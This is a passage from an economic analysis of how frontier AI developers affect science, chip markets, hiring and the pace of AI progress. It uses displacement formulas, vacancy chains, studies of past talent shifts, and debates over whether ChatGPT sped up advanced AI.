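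They answer that finance has grown enormously since 1960, while share and bond prices have become no better at predicting companies' earnings. If so, the people who joined later added little, even if the earlier ones were valuable. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests that finance might be good on average but harmful if it grows.

Many quants could probably leave trading with little effect on markets. If five firms are racing to spot the same mispriced share and one loses a quant, another will correct the price almost as soon. So AI developers probably do little harm when they hire from trading firms, and may do some good.

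That gain shrinks if the trading firm then hires a physicist to fill the vacancy. Physics would lose someone because of the AI developer's recruitment, even though the developer never approached a physicist. Drawing technical people into finance seems to have had drawbacks before. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) cites an earlier study which found that engineers drawn into finance by the boom of the 2000s were less likely to start companies later.

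### Fields that suddenly lost or gained researchers

#### AI professors who left universities

A professor who leaves also stops teaching. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) counted 211 AI professors who fully or partially left universities between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. They then studied 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI companies.

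Researchers compared graduates whose universities had lost more or fewer tenured (permanent) professors four to six years before graduation. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of variation) in these losses was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders, and those founders raised 20% less early funding, or about $1.66 million less.

Professors who left one to three years before their students graduated made no significant difference, perhaps because the students had already learned from them. The effect was stronger for deep-learning professors, for the top ten computer science departments, and for students with a master's degree or doctorate.

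General decline at a university is an unlikely explanation for its loss of both professors and founders, because Gofman and Jin found no similar fall in other information technology start-ups from the same universities. A local slump is also unlikely, since 87% of the founders set up their companies in a different city. It is harder to rule out that departing professors later recruited students who would otherwise have started companies, though the timing makes this less likely.

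The effect on the number of founders is modest. If every university had lost one standard deviation more professors, there would have been 5% fewer founders, or about 25 fewer over nine years. Some of the missing founders would have done useful work elsewhere, and Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* notes that the professors kept innovating in their new jobs. But good teaching leads to more than start-ups, so the full loss could be larger.

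Untenured professors' departures had no significant effect, which suggests that hiring new PhDs takes less teaching away from universities than hiring senior professors. The delay also matters for AI developers, because teaching lost to the pay race that began in 2025 might not affect start-ups until the early 2030s.

#### Soviet mathematicians who came to America

American mathematics instead gained researchers after the Soviet Union collapsed. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), a summary of research by George Borjas and Kirk Doran. Soviet mathematicians were strong in some topics and hardly worked on others, so Borjas and Doran could use records of publications, citations and employers to compare American mathematicians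 who suddenly faced new competition with those who didn't.

Americans whose research overlapped most with the Soviets' became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The newcomers' work roughly made up for the Americans' lost output, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much.

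The likely reason is that universities had a limited number of jobs for mathematicians, and journals had limited space. If the same holds in reverse, a mathematician who leaves for AI makes room for someone else, and mathematics loses only the difference between their work. Most fields have many more PhDs than permanent posts, so capable people are waiting. But the replacement for an outstanding mathematician may not be as good, and AI developers try hardest to hire the outstanding ones.

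The result also applies to the field that people join. If AI developers are short of chips for experiments, a newly hired physicist may take part of another researcher's share, as the Soviet arrivals took jobs and journal space. AI research would then gain less from the move than the physicist produces.

#### Russian physicists who emigrated or gave up science

*Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (Shiltsev, 2025) estimates that about 5% of Russia's researchers, or 15,000 to 20,000 people, emigrated permanently. They included 2,000 to 3,000 specialists in particle physics, nuclear physics and related areas, who made up perhaps 5 to 7% of the world's researchers in those subjects.

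Many of the emigrants did very well. Since the late 1990s, scientists from the former Soviet Union have made up about 6 to 7% of new fellows in three American Physical Society divisions that cover these subjects. Emigrants also helped colleagues at home by co-supervising students and arranging access to equipment.

Roughly half of Russia's researchers left science for business, education or technical services during the 1990s and 2000s, about ten times as many as emigrated. The emigrants still published physics that anyone could read, so the world kept most of their work. A physicist who joins an AI developer is in this respect closer to the Russians who left science, because their results no longer contribute to physics, although they may contribute to AI research.

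Shiltsev describes what happened but doesn't estimate the effect of emigration alone. Research funding collapsed at the same time, and many of those who left could have achieved little if they had stayed. American and European physics departments are in much better condition, so losing a researcher to AI probably harms them more than a similar loss harmed a Russian institute with no money for equipment.

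### What happened to people who joined the last technology boom

People who move to AI may also lose something themselves. Hombert and Matray followed skilled French workers from 1994 to 2015, using records that employers must file. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, the share of new skilled workers who started in information and communication technology rose from 17% to 31%. It fell back to 19% when the boom ended. Experienced workers barely moved between industries, so nearly all of the shift came from people choosing a first job. The shift from physics to AI may also come mostly from people choosing a first job.

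Workers who joined during the boom started on 5% higher pay than similar workers elsewhere, but by 2015 they earned 6% less. Over their first fifteen years, they earned about €18,000 (4%) less in total.

People who had entered the industry before the boom also ended up about 6% behind, so the gap probably didn't arise because the boom attracted weaker workers. A permanent fall in demand for technology workers is also an unlikely explanation, because people who joined after the crash soon caught up with their peers elsewhere.

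Hombert and Matray concluded that the skills people learned during the boom had become outdated. Only workers in technical jobs fell behind, not managers in the same industry, and most of the loss came from slow pay growth within jobs rather than from layoffs. A newer version of the study, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), adds that investors' money went disproportionately to the firms whose workers later lost the most productivity.

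Skills in AI may become outdated even faster, especially now that AI systems write much of developers' code. Someone who spends five years learning to train one generation of models reliably may find that the next generation doesn't need that work. The top recruits will probably still be better off financially, because their pay rises are far above 5% and could outweigh much lower earnings later.

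Workers bear most of this loss themselves, so it is not mainly an externality. Others also lose if a boom ends and the people it attracted can no longer do the science, teaching or engineering they trained for.

### What AI gives back to science

People who leave for AI developers sometimes help the sciences they left. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Jumper had studied physics and theoretical chemistry. Biologists around the world use the predictions for free, a large external benefit. AI developers also benefited from the sciences, because breakthroughs like this relied on data that scientists had often spent decades collecting and checking, as Ferguson and colleagues point out.

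#### More papers on fewer topics

The broadest evidence on scientists' output comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers used AI in their research. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine, according to Physics World.

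Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.85 times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. They also become research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But where scientists adopt AI, the range of topics they study shrinks by 4.63% and their engagement with one another falls by 22%.

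AI itself probably accounts for only part of the threefold difference. Ambitious scientists with good funding may be quicker to adopt new tools, and they would publish more anyway. Much of the period also came before today's language models. Using AI then often meant training a special-purpose model to sort data. The narrowing could occur because AI works best where scientists already have plenty of data, so they do more of that work. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, from a centre involved in the research, attributes the narrowing to incentives that lead scientists to improve on what they already know.

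Even a small part of the measured gain could outweigh the loss of people. If 5% of a field's researchers leave for AI, the remaining 95% need to produce only 5.3% more to make up for it. But a field's access to better tools doesn't depend on how many of its own researchers leave. A physics department that loses three researchers to Anthropic gets the same version of Claude as a department that loses nobody. One more departure is justified only if that person's work makes the tools better or available sooner.

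#### How physicists see it

Physicists who use AI in their own work disagree about how much it can speed up their field. *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics* (Thais, Hashimoto et al., 2025) summarises a discussion among more than 20 of them in Santa Barbara. Participants expected AI to speed up "normal science", work on known problems with established methods. But they said that progress in physics depends on designing, building and running large experiments, since the field mostly has enough ideas and predictions. They also said that AI had not yet done much to improve the most important experiments.

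By October 2026 a larger group of particle theorists had become more ambitious about AI. In *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*, Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026) describe coding agents that do difficult calculations with little expert guidance, and AI systems that helped physicists find new formulas for particle collisions. They expect current or near-term AI to take over much of theorists' routine work, such as running simulations and testing whole families of theories. Their paper is also a bid for a share of a US government programme on AI in science, so they had reason to stress the opportunities.

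The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because theorists can often check a result without building anything. They also suggest that physics loses least when the people who leave mainly do mathematics, programming and data analysis. AI developers hire physicists for these skills, and AI tools can now do part of the work. A language model is less help to a laboratory that loses the person who knows how to build its detector.

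Fleming and colleagues say the best models are much more useful for theoretical physics than freely downloadable ones, which they place six months to a year behind. A subscription to the best models can be a serious expense for a student or postdoc, and running custom agents costs far more. Because scientists pay for these tools, only the value they get above the price is an external benefit of AI development.

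Developers, in turn, get some of what they need from science without paying for it. Diffusion models, which generate images, use the mathematics that describes the random motion of particles in a liquid, and physicists have helped design other kinds of AI model. Ferguson and colleagues add that publicly funded research trained much of the workforce that AI companies now hire. If developers hired away too many of the people who do this research and teaching, they would eventually have fewer new ideas to borrow and fewer graduates to recruit.

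## How much one developer adds to what would have happened anyway

When a developer buys 1,000 accelerators, suppliers make some of them because of the order and would have sold the rest to other customers, so the total supply grows by less than 1,000. Hiring and fundraising work similarly, because many of the researchers and much of the money would have gone into AI anyway.

### The displacement formula

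Suppose a developer buys an extra batch of accelerators equal to x% of the market. At the old price, buyers now want more than suppliers make, so the price rises by some percentage, p. Suppliers respond by making s × p% more, where s is the elasticity of supply. Other buyers take d × p% less, where d is the elasticity of demand, written here as a positive number. The price stops rising when the extra output and the other buyers' cuts together cover the purchase:

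x = s × p + d × p

Solving for the price rise gives

p = x / (s + d)

For each unit the developer buys, total output grows by s / (s + d) units, and other buyers give up the remaining d / (s + d) units, which is the displacement.

The table gives two examples, with invented elasticities, for a purchase equal to 5% of the market. An order that large is plausible, since OpenAI alone used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

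| Illustration | s | d | New output per unit bought | Taken from other buyers | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories are full | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 8.3% |
| Suppliers have years to expand | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.7% |

A steep price rise doesn't always mean a lot of displacement. If other buyers in the first case were less willing to give up their chips, with a d of 0.2, a third of each unit would come from new output, but the price would rise by almost 17%.

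The formula also applies when a developer buys less. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* derives the same ratio from a small drop in demand for a commodity. In the first case, if a developer cancels an order for 100 accelerators, the price falls, other customers buy 83 more, and output falls by 17.

Oil is a real example of partial displacement, from the seller's side. According to DeSmog, Pete Erickson of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who co-wrote a study of US oil production, said each barrel left undeveloped reduces world consumption by about half a barrel. Other producers supply the other half, which implies that supply and demand are about equally elastic.

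### What is known about the elasticities

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of either elasticity for AI accelerators or HBM. Elasticities are hard to measure because price and quantity affect each other. In 2026, customers rented more accelerators at higher prices, which could be misread as evidence that higher prices increase demand.

To avoid this problem, researchers look for price changes that aren't caused by demand. Siebert and Zulehner studied twelve generations of DRAM sold between 1974 and 2004, using changes in the price of silicon, among other things. Expensive silicon makes memory cost more to produce but doesn't affect how much of it people want.

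There are more estimates of price elasticity for cloud computing. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, collected several while studying whether cryptocurrencies would use less electricity if their computers did useful calculations. They stress that the estimates cover rented virtual machines, not computing in general. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, in *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, found that demand was modestly elastic for public clouds but extremely inelastic for buying or renting servers. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes a low elasticity for AI computing, because electricity and computing costs are a small part of what AI services are worth.

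| Market | Elasticity of demand | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's early public cloud, 2013 | 1.2 | Jiang, Lee and Zomaya's estimate, cited by Hull and Sattath |
| Groups of cloud virtual machines | 0.63 to 0.94 | recent study cited by Hull and Sattath |
| Cloud machines rented on demand or from spare capacity | about 0.5 | recent study cited by Hull and Sattath |
| AI computing | 0.2 to 0.7 (assumed) | *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* |
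| One generation of DRAM | 3.03 | Siebert and Zulehner |

The DRAM figure is high because buyers could switch to another generation of chip. When the price of the closest substitutes rose by 1%, sales of a given generation rose by 1.85%. If the prices of that generation and its substitutes all rise by 1%, its sales should fall by only about 1.2%. The 1.2% figure is the better comparison for 2026, when nearly all memory became more expensive.

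Even an elasticity of 1.2 looks too high for a single year. Memory cost phone makers about four times as much in August 2026 as a year earlier. At that elasticity, they would have cut their purchases by about 80%, but IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% this year. Many phones now also contain less memory, so suppose phone makers buy a quarter less of it in total. The elasticity would then be about 0.2. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since companies with long contracts didn't pay the full increase.

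*Convex Supply Curves* (Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar, 2020) studied how US manufacturing industries responded to changes in demand between 1972 and 2011. A plant with idle machines can fill new orders at its usual price, but a plant at capacity can only charge more. An industry's response therefore depends on how many of its plants are at capacity. When demand rose by the same amount, industries near capacity raised prices six times as much, and output half as much, as industries with plenty of spare capacity.

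Their estimates for the busiest industries imply an elasticity of supply of about 1.6 to 2.4. Combined with the recent cloud estimates, this would mean that 63% to 83% of each unit bought is new output. That range is a reasonable guess for the effect of a purchase over several years. The first illustration is probably closer for 2026, because a memory maker needs much longer to build a factory than an average manufacturer needs to add shifts or machines.

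### Where the formula breaks down

#### Waiting lists

The formula assumes that the price rises until buyers want exactly as much as suppliers make. In 2026 the price often hasn't risen that far. SK Hynix's customers asked for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and SemiAnalysis found that customers who had secured GPUs by the hour kept them even after prices rose. In a market like this, an extra order may raise neither output nor the price, in which case every unit it fills would otherwise have gone to another customer.

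Waiting lists also change who goes without chips. A price rise pushes out buyers who can't or won't pay more. When sellers instead choose their customers, they may turn away a start-up that would have paid more than the customer that got the chips.

*Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026), which studies the market for running finished models, points out that scarce capacity has an unpriced value when the machines are full, and that some work can wait because it has a deadline rather than a fixed starting time. Displacing such work may therefore mean delaying it. A university group that gets its GPUs in September rather than March loses six months, which matters a lot to a student who has to graduate in the summer.

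#### A seller without competitors

A seller without competitors, such as ASML, chooses its own price, so its output doesn't follow a fixed supply curve. If it has spare capacity, it may serve a new customer at the old price, which leaves other buyers no worse off. But if the new customer cares little about price, the seller may earn more by raising its price for everyone. Other buyers then buy less, even though the seller could have made enough for all of them.

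#### Very large purchases

The formula is accurate only for small changes. If s is 0.1 and d is 0.5, the formula gives a price increase of 8.3% for a purchase of 5% of the market. Solving the equation exactly, with constant elasticities, gives 8.8%. For a purchase of 40%, the share of world memory that news reports attributed to OpenAI, the formula gives 67% and the exact solution is 116%. The real increase could be larger, because supply becomes less elastic as factories approach full capacity.

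#### Contracts that pay for factories

A long contract can persuade a manufacturer to build a factory, which increases supply at every price. Suppose a developer agrees to buy 10 wafers of memory a month for five years. For the first two years, manufacturers can make only two extra wafers a month, so other buyers lose eight. A new factory then opens and raises the extra output to 15 wafers a month, so other buyers gain five. Over the five years, they lose 192 wafers and gain 180, so the losses and gains nearly cancel out. However, the people who went without a phone during the shortage may not be the ones who buy a cheaper phone later.

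Employ America, a policy research group, argued during the pandemic-era chip shortage that simple textbook models explained little because supply and demand were so intertwined. Higher demand had itself led to more capacity. This is a good reason to apply the formula only to the first year or two after a purchase.

But the manufacturer might have built the factory anyway. If one developer withdrew from a contract with SK Hynix, a waiting customer could probably finance the same production line.

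### Vacancy chains

When a developer hires a researcher from another company, that company usually looks for a replacement, who leaves a vacancy somewhere else. Sociologists call this a vacancy chain. It ends when an employer recruits someone from outside the field or leaves the job empty.

Suppose a developer hires a senior researcher from a rival for a new job. The rival replaces the researcher with someone from a start-up, and the start-up recruits a graduate who would otherwise have joined an ordinary software company. The numbers below are invented values for a year of each person's work.

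| Person | Without the new job | With the new job |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | rival developer: 8 | hiring developer: 10 |
| Mid-level researcher | start-up: 5 | rival developer: 7 |
| Graduate | software company: 2 | start-up: 4 |

The new employee does work worth 10, but the total for AI research rises by only 8, from 13 to 21. The software company loses work worth 2. A count of the people who moved directly from software companies to frontier developers would not show this loss.

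The displacement formula has a close parallel here. A chain of vacancies that ends with a newcomer adds a person to the field, like new output from a factory, while one that ends with an empty job only moves people around. Either way, employers lose work while jobs are open. If they fill three out of four vacancies from within the field, the average chain has four vacancies. If each stays open for four months, employers lose 16 months of work per chain on average, even if they eventually fill every job.

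The chain of replacements is shorter when a person is hard to replace. If only a handful of people know how to build a certain particle detector, the laboratory may leave the job empty or appoint someone much less experienced. Most of the loss then falls on the employer the person left. This fits Gofman and Jin's finding that fewer start-ups followed when senior AI professors left, but not when junior ones did.

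A recruit's effect also depends on whom the developer could have hired instead. If its first choice would do work worth 10 and its second choice work worth 9, hiring the first choice adds only 1 to the developer's output. Hiring the second choice would have started a similar chain of replacements at that candidate's employer. A recruit therefore makes the most difference when neither the old employer nor the developer could have found anyone comparable.

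### How rivals react

Rivals may buy more chips because they fear falling behind, or fewer because they decide they can't catch up. Let r be the number of extra units that rivals order for each unit the developer buys, once everyone has finished reacting. Total demand then shifts by 1 + r units. Output rises by (1 + r) × s / (s + d), and the price by (1 + r) × x / (s + d).

In the full-factory illustration, a purchase of 5% of the market raised the price by 8.3%. The increase would be 12.5% if r were 0.5, 4.2% if r were −0.5, and zero if r were −1, because rivals would then cancel the effect completely. The value of r shouldn't include cases where rivals buy less because chips cost more, since d already covers those.

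#### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Google's management soon declared a "code red", and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Microsoft, which already owned part of OpenAI, agreed to invest billions more in January 2023 and then built a chatbot into its search engine, Bing.

These reactions were quick, but Google's spending took longer to change. Alphabet's capital spending was about $31 billion in 2022, $32 billion in 2023 and $53 billion in 2024. At first, Google seems to have mainly redirected staff and chips it already had. So for chip purchases, r was probably small in the first year and larger after that. Not all of the later increase was a reaction to OpenAI, because by then Google could see for itself that customers wanted AI products.

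#### After DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable reasoning model that it had apparently trained cheaply. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors feared developers would need fewer chips. But in the following weeks, Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases in capital spending. Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, which is unusually direct evidence that a rival affected its timing.

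More efficient methods can raise or lower demand for chips. Suppose a new method halves the computing needed for each task, and the price of a task halves too. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, customers run about 41% more tasks, and total computing falls by 29%. With an elasticity of 1.2, they run 130% more, and total computing rises by 15%. Hull and Sattath compare this to Jevons' paradox, named after the economist who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient.

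Most of the recent cloud estimates are below 1, so efficiency alone would probably have reduced chip purchases in the short run. Purchases rose, though, and better models, new uses and competition between developers could all have contributed. It isn't possible to say how much of the rise was a response to DeepSeek.

#### Rivals that gave up

Competition has also led some companies to stop building frontier models. Inflection AI raised more than $1 billion to build its own models and a consumer chatbot. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. Total demand may not have fallen, because the researchers went to a larger company with more chips, although the loss of one company trying to reach the frontier suggests a negative r.

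A stable group of two or three leading developers could discourage others more effectively. A newcomer might spend $10 billion on a model, and the leaders might cut their prices or release something better the next month. Investors who expect this may not fund the newcomer. Such decisions are hard to count because people rarely announce that they decided against starting a company.

#### Evidence from other industries

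In 2013 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen published a study of research spending by US firms. They used patents to see which firms worked on similar technology, and sales to see which competed for the same customers. This let them estimate separately how much a firm gains by learning from another firm's research and how much it loses when that research draws customers away. The gains were larger, and the economists estimated that the return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

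The study found some signs that firms did more research when their competitors did, but this result was less certain than the others. Its data predate the current AI boom and cover many industries where being a few months late matters less than it does in AI. The study makes a positive r plausible for AI developers but doesn't show how large it is.

#### Why 2026 is hard to interpret

The largest cloud companies are on course to spend about 70% more on capital projects in 2026 than in 2025. Each may be reacting to the others, or all of them may be reacting to the same growth in demand, which could raise their spending at the same time even if none were copying the others.

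Timing used to help separate one developer's effect from what would have happened anyway. A company that changed its plans a week after ChatGPT's release was plausibly responding to it. By 2026, developers were releasing models so often that nearly every investment decision came a few weeks after some rival's release, so timing no longer helped.

### Would it have happened anyway?

People often defend a developer's effect on the field by saying that someone else would have done the same thing. This combines several claims, for example that another company would have found the same idea with different staff, or that the same investors would have paid for it two years later. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

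#### Investors

If Anthropic had never existed, some of its investors might have funded OpenAI. Others might have chosen a start-up with less interest in safety, or put their money into property. Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, could have spent more on their own models.

Suppose a developer raises $10 billion. Cloud companies provide $4 billion, of which they would otherwise have spent $3 billion on their own AI projects. Venture capital firms provide another $4 billion, half of which they would otherwise have put into other AI companies. The last $2 billion comes from pension funds that would have bought government bonds. Total investment in AI then rises by $5 billion, half of what the developer raised. With different investors, it could rise by anything from almost nothing to the full $10 billion. It could rise by more if the developer's success persuades other people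 to invest in AI.

The investors' alternatives can be combined with the displacement formula. If a share a of the money would have bought the same kind of chips anyway, each unit the developer buys adds this much to the world's output:

(1 − a) × (1 + r) × s / (s + d)

If factories are full, so that only 20% of extra demand leads to extra production, and half of a developer's money would have gone to chips anyway, buying 100 accelerators adds about 10 to the world's supply. If suppliers have years to expand, so that production rises by half of the extra demand, and only 20% of the money would have gone to chips anyway, the same purchase adds about 40. These values are guesses, and both sets are reasonable. Until someone measures the inputs better, it is hard to defend confident claims that a developer's purchases make no difference or that they add fully to the world's supply.

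#### Staff

Anthropic's founders were already working on frontier models at OpenAI, so their departure did not immediately bring anyone new into the field, but OpenAI could then recruit others to fill the vacancies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity were all trying to recruit quants in 2025, so a quant who joined one might well have joined another. Some of Anthropic's researchers, however, joined because of its focus on safety. They might have refused to work for any other developer and gone to a university or charity instead.

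#### Ideas

Researchers often reach similar ideas at about the same time, especially when they read the same papers and have similar equipment. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Google had a reasoning model by December, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

This shows that other companies had the skills to build such models, but it is weaker evidence that they would have done so on the same schedule without o1. Once o1 existed, they knew the approach worked and could decide to put more people and chips into it. Better evidence would be a rival that had nearly finished the same work before it learned of another developer's success. Developers keep most of their unfinished research secret, so outsiders can rarely get such evidence.

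#### Dates

Making an event happen sooner could matter even if it would certainly have happened later. But the effect is easy to exaggerate, because a developer that releases a product three months early doesn't necessarily bring all later progress forward by three months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, so the public reaction to ChatGPT can't have made that training run happen sooner. The reaction could have affected when OpenAI released GPT-4 and how much money and talent went into later models.

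Critics reply that delays add up, because a product that appears earlier also attracts investors and students earlier, and they help build the next product. But companies such as Google already had plenty of money and staff when ChatGPT appeared, so they could keep improving their models at close to full speed even without new investors.

### Can one more competitor enlarge the whole field?

Critics of Anthropic argued in 2023 that very few companies could match OpenAI. They said that without Anthropic, OpenAI would have felt less pressure to add features and release new models. A second strong start-up also showed investors that it was possible to compete with OpenAI, which may have encouraged them to fund others.

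Evidence from customers gives this argument some support. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among many companies' models. Some new models mainly attracted new users, while others mainly took users from existing models. Many apps used several models at once, so a new competitor could gain customers without its rivals losing them. But the study is preliminary, and OpenRouter's customers switch models more easily than most. The study also measures use, so it doesn't show whether a new model increased investment.

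Defenders reply that the field is now too large for one new company to change much. A start-up that raised $2 billion in 2026 would add about 0.3% to the $770 billion that the largest cloud companies are on course to spend this year, even if none of that money would otherwise have gone to AI. Existing developers already have so many competitors that one more probably adds little pressure. By the same reasoning, a new company may have had much more influence in 2021 or 2022, when the field was small.

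The argument that one developer adds little to what would have happened anyway is strong for a new start-up but weaker for the companies already at the frontier. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had 7 or 8% of the world's AI compute and a fifth of the five leading developers' total. If it had stopped buying chips, other customers would have bought many of them instead, but they might have used them to run existing models rather than to train new ones.

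Investment totals can also understate a small company's influence. DeepSeek spent very little compared with the American cloud companies, yet OpenAI changed its release plans because of DeepSeek's model. A start-up may have a negligible effect on the chip market even when its ideas spread quickly.

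## Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

Extra money can bring advanced AI forward by giving developers more chips and researchers at an earlier date. The world's AI computing power has been tripling each year, so it takes about a month to grow by 10%. If investors gave the whole field 10% more computing power from now on, developers would reach any given amount about a month early. In general, if computing power multiplies by g each year, a lasting increase of a share a brings each level forward by

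ln(1 + a) / ln(g) years

Extra researchers have a similar effect if they find methods that get better results from the same chips. Their effect is harder to express in weeks, because people who work on a problem at the same time often duplicate each other's work and compete for chips to test their ideas.

Money has mattered so much because each generation of models cost far more than the last. Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* gives rough training costs of $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4, and a very unreliable estimate of $2.5 billion for GPT-5. If the cost rose 25-fold twice more, one model would cost about $1.6 trillion, twice what the largest cloud companies are on trend to spend on capital projects in 2026. A developer that raises money early can train the next generation early, but nobody can afford many more increases of that size.

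Some people consider the earlier arrival of advanced AI the largest side effect of building frontier models, because it would leave everyone less time to prepare for dangerous systems. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe should regard faster public progress as obviously bad. Others welcome an earlier arrival because advanced AI could cure diseases or protect people from other dangers.

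Delaying advanced AI could either save or lose many lives. About 60 million people die each year, or five million a month. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a month's delay means 500,000 more deaths. But if an extra month of preparation lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it saves about 800,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. The one-tenth and 0.01-point figures are both invented, and a small change to either could reverse the result.

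### How much sooner did ChatGPT make advanced AI?

In early 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that the method had made ChatGPT a success. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

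Christiano thought this estimate was far too high. In his view, ChatGPT had such an impact because people had underestimated language models, and they would have noticed their mistake anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He therefore thought ChatGPT had brought investment forward, and that the useful question was how many dollars and by how long.

Habryka based the estimate on total AI investment in 2023, which was perhaps $200 to $500 billion and could vary by about 50% depending on market conditions and which products succeeded. Products accounted for about half of that variation, or $50 to $125 billion. ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to reach $10 billion, which Habryka found plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

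The total was probably too high. Another commenter suggested about $50 billion for the major companies, and Alphabet's capital spending in 2023 was only $32 billion. With a smaller total, the same reasoning gives a smaller effect in dollars, but the effect is still 2% to 5% of all AI investment. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that percentage, but they still disagreed about how many weeks it was worth.

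| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment | 2% to 5% | 2% to 5% |
| Effect of that money on each dollar's contribution to advanced AI | no adjustment | 3 to 5 times the average |
| Speed-up from the extra money alone | 1 to 2 weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only a year | 3 to 10 weeks, if the adjustment applies to Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks |
| Speed-up from releasing ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

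Christiano gave no calculation for the 1 to 2 weeks, but the formula above gives a similar result. If computing power triples each year, a lasting increase of 2% to 5% saves 7 to 16 days.

Most of the gap comes from Habryka's belief that the new money would go more directly into building advanced AI than ordinary AI investment does. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI fits that belief, but Habryka described the adjustment as hugely uncertain. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, and expected the initial extra investment to attract more. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, Habryka raised an earlier estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%.

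Christiano had also objected that if every influence on AI investment were as large as Habryka claimed, together they would account for far more variation than there is. He later conceded that this doesn't follow. Independent effects partly cancel out, so a hundred causes that each move investment by $10 billion would together typically move it by $100 billion, not $1 trillion (the squares add, and 100 × 10² = 100²). This weakens the similar argument he made later that year against the people most worried about acceleration.

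### The overhang argument

A speed-up may be partly temporary. An overhang is unused room for fast progress, such as idle chips, unspent money or untried ideas. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argued that using up an overhang now leaves less for later. If AI developers buy all the available GPUs, they can train bigger models the next year. The next boost requires TSMC to make more GPUs, and the one after that requires chipmakers to build new factories, which takes years.

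He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents (programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps) would later slow it by half a day, and he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He thought the argument applied to some extent to most AI investment in 2023, but less to hardware or to making models more efficient.

This share is the payback fraction, f. When f is 0.5, advanced AI still arrives half a day earlier, but people may gain from having less time now and more time later. Christiano expected researchers to do much more safety work once they could study dangerous behaviour in powerful systems, and governments to respond mainly to what AI could already do. He guessed that a day with very powerful AI would be worth at least twice as much as a day in 2023.

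If a later day is worth v present days, speeding up by one day now changes the total value of the time available by

f × v − 1

The trade breaks even when f × v = 1, for example when f = 0.5 and v = 2. The table shows the gain or loss, measured in present days, for other values.

| Payback fraction | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| f = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
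| f = 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| f = −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

Christiano thought that losing a day now to gain half a day later was "probably" a good trade, presumably because he thought a day later could be worth well over twice as much as a day now. The slowdown also has to come before dangerous AI does. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028 and a chip shortage slows progress in 2029, the slowdown doesn't help anyone prepare.

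He was most confident about the past. He thought the world would have been safer if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using many more of that era's weaker computers, because further progress would have been very expensive and easier to regulate. But by 2023 he considered further acceleration harmful on balance, because society was investing much more in understanding and adapting to the AI it already had.

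### Existing chips and new factories

The payback fraction can also be negative, as in the last row of the table. Christiano pointed out that if every input to AI progress moved forward by a day, advanced AI would arrive exactly one day earlier, so the average payback across all kinds of progress is zero. He expected the payback to be above zero for software and investment in machine learning, and well below zero for improvements in the number or quality of chips.

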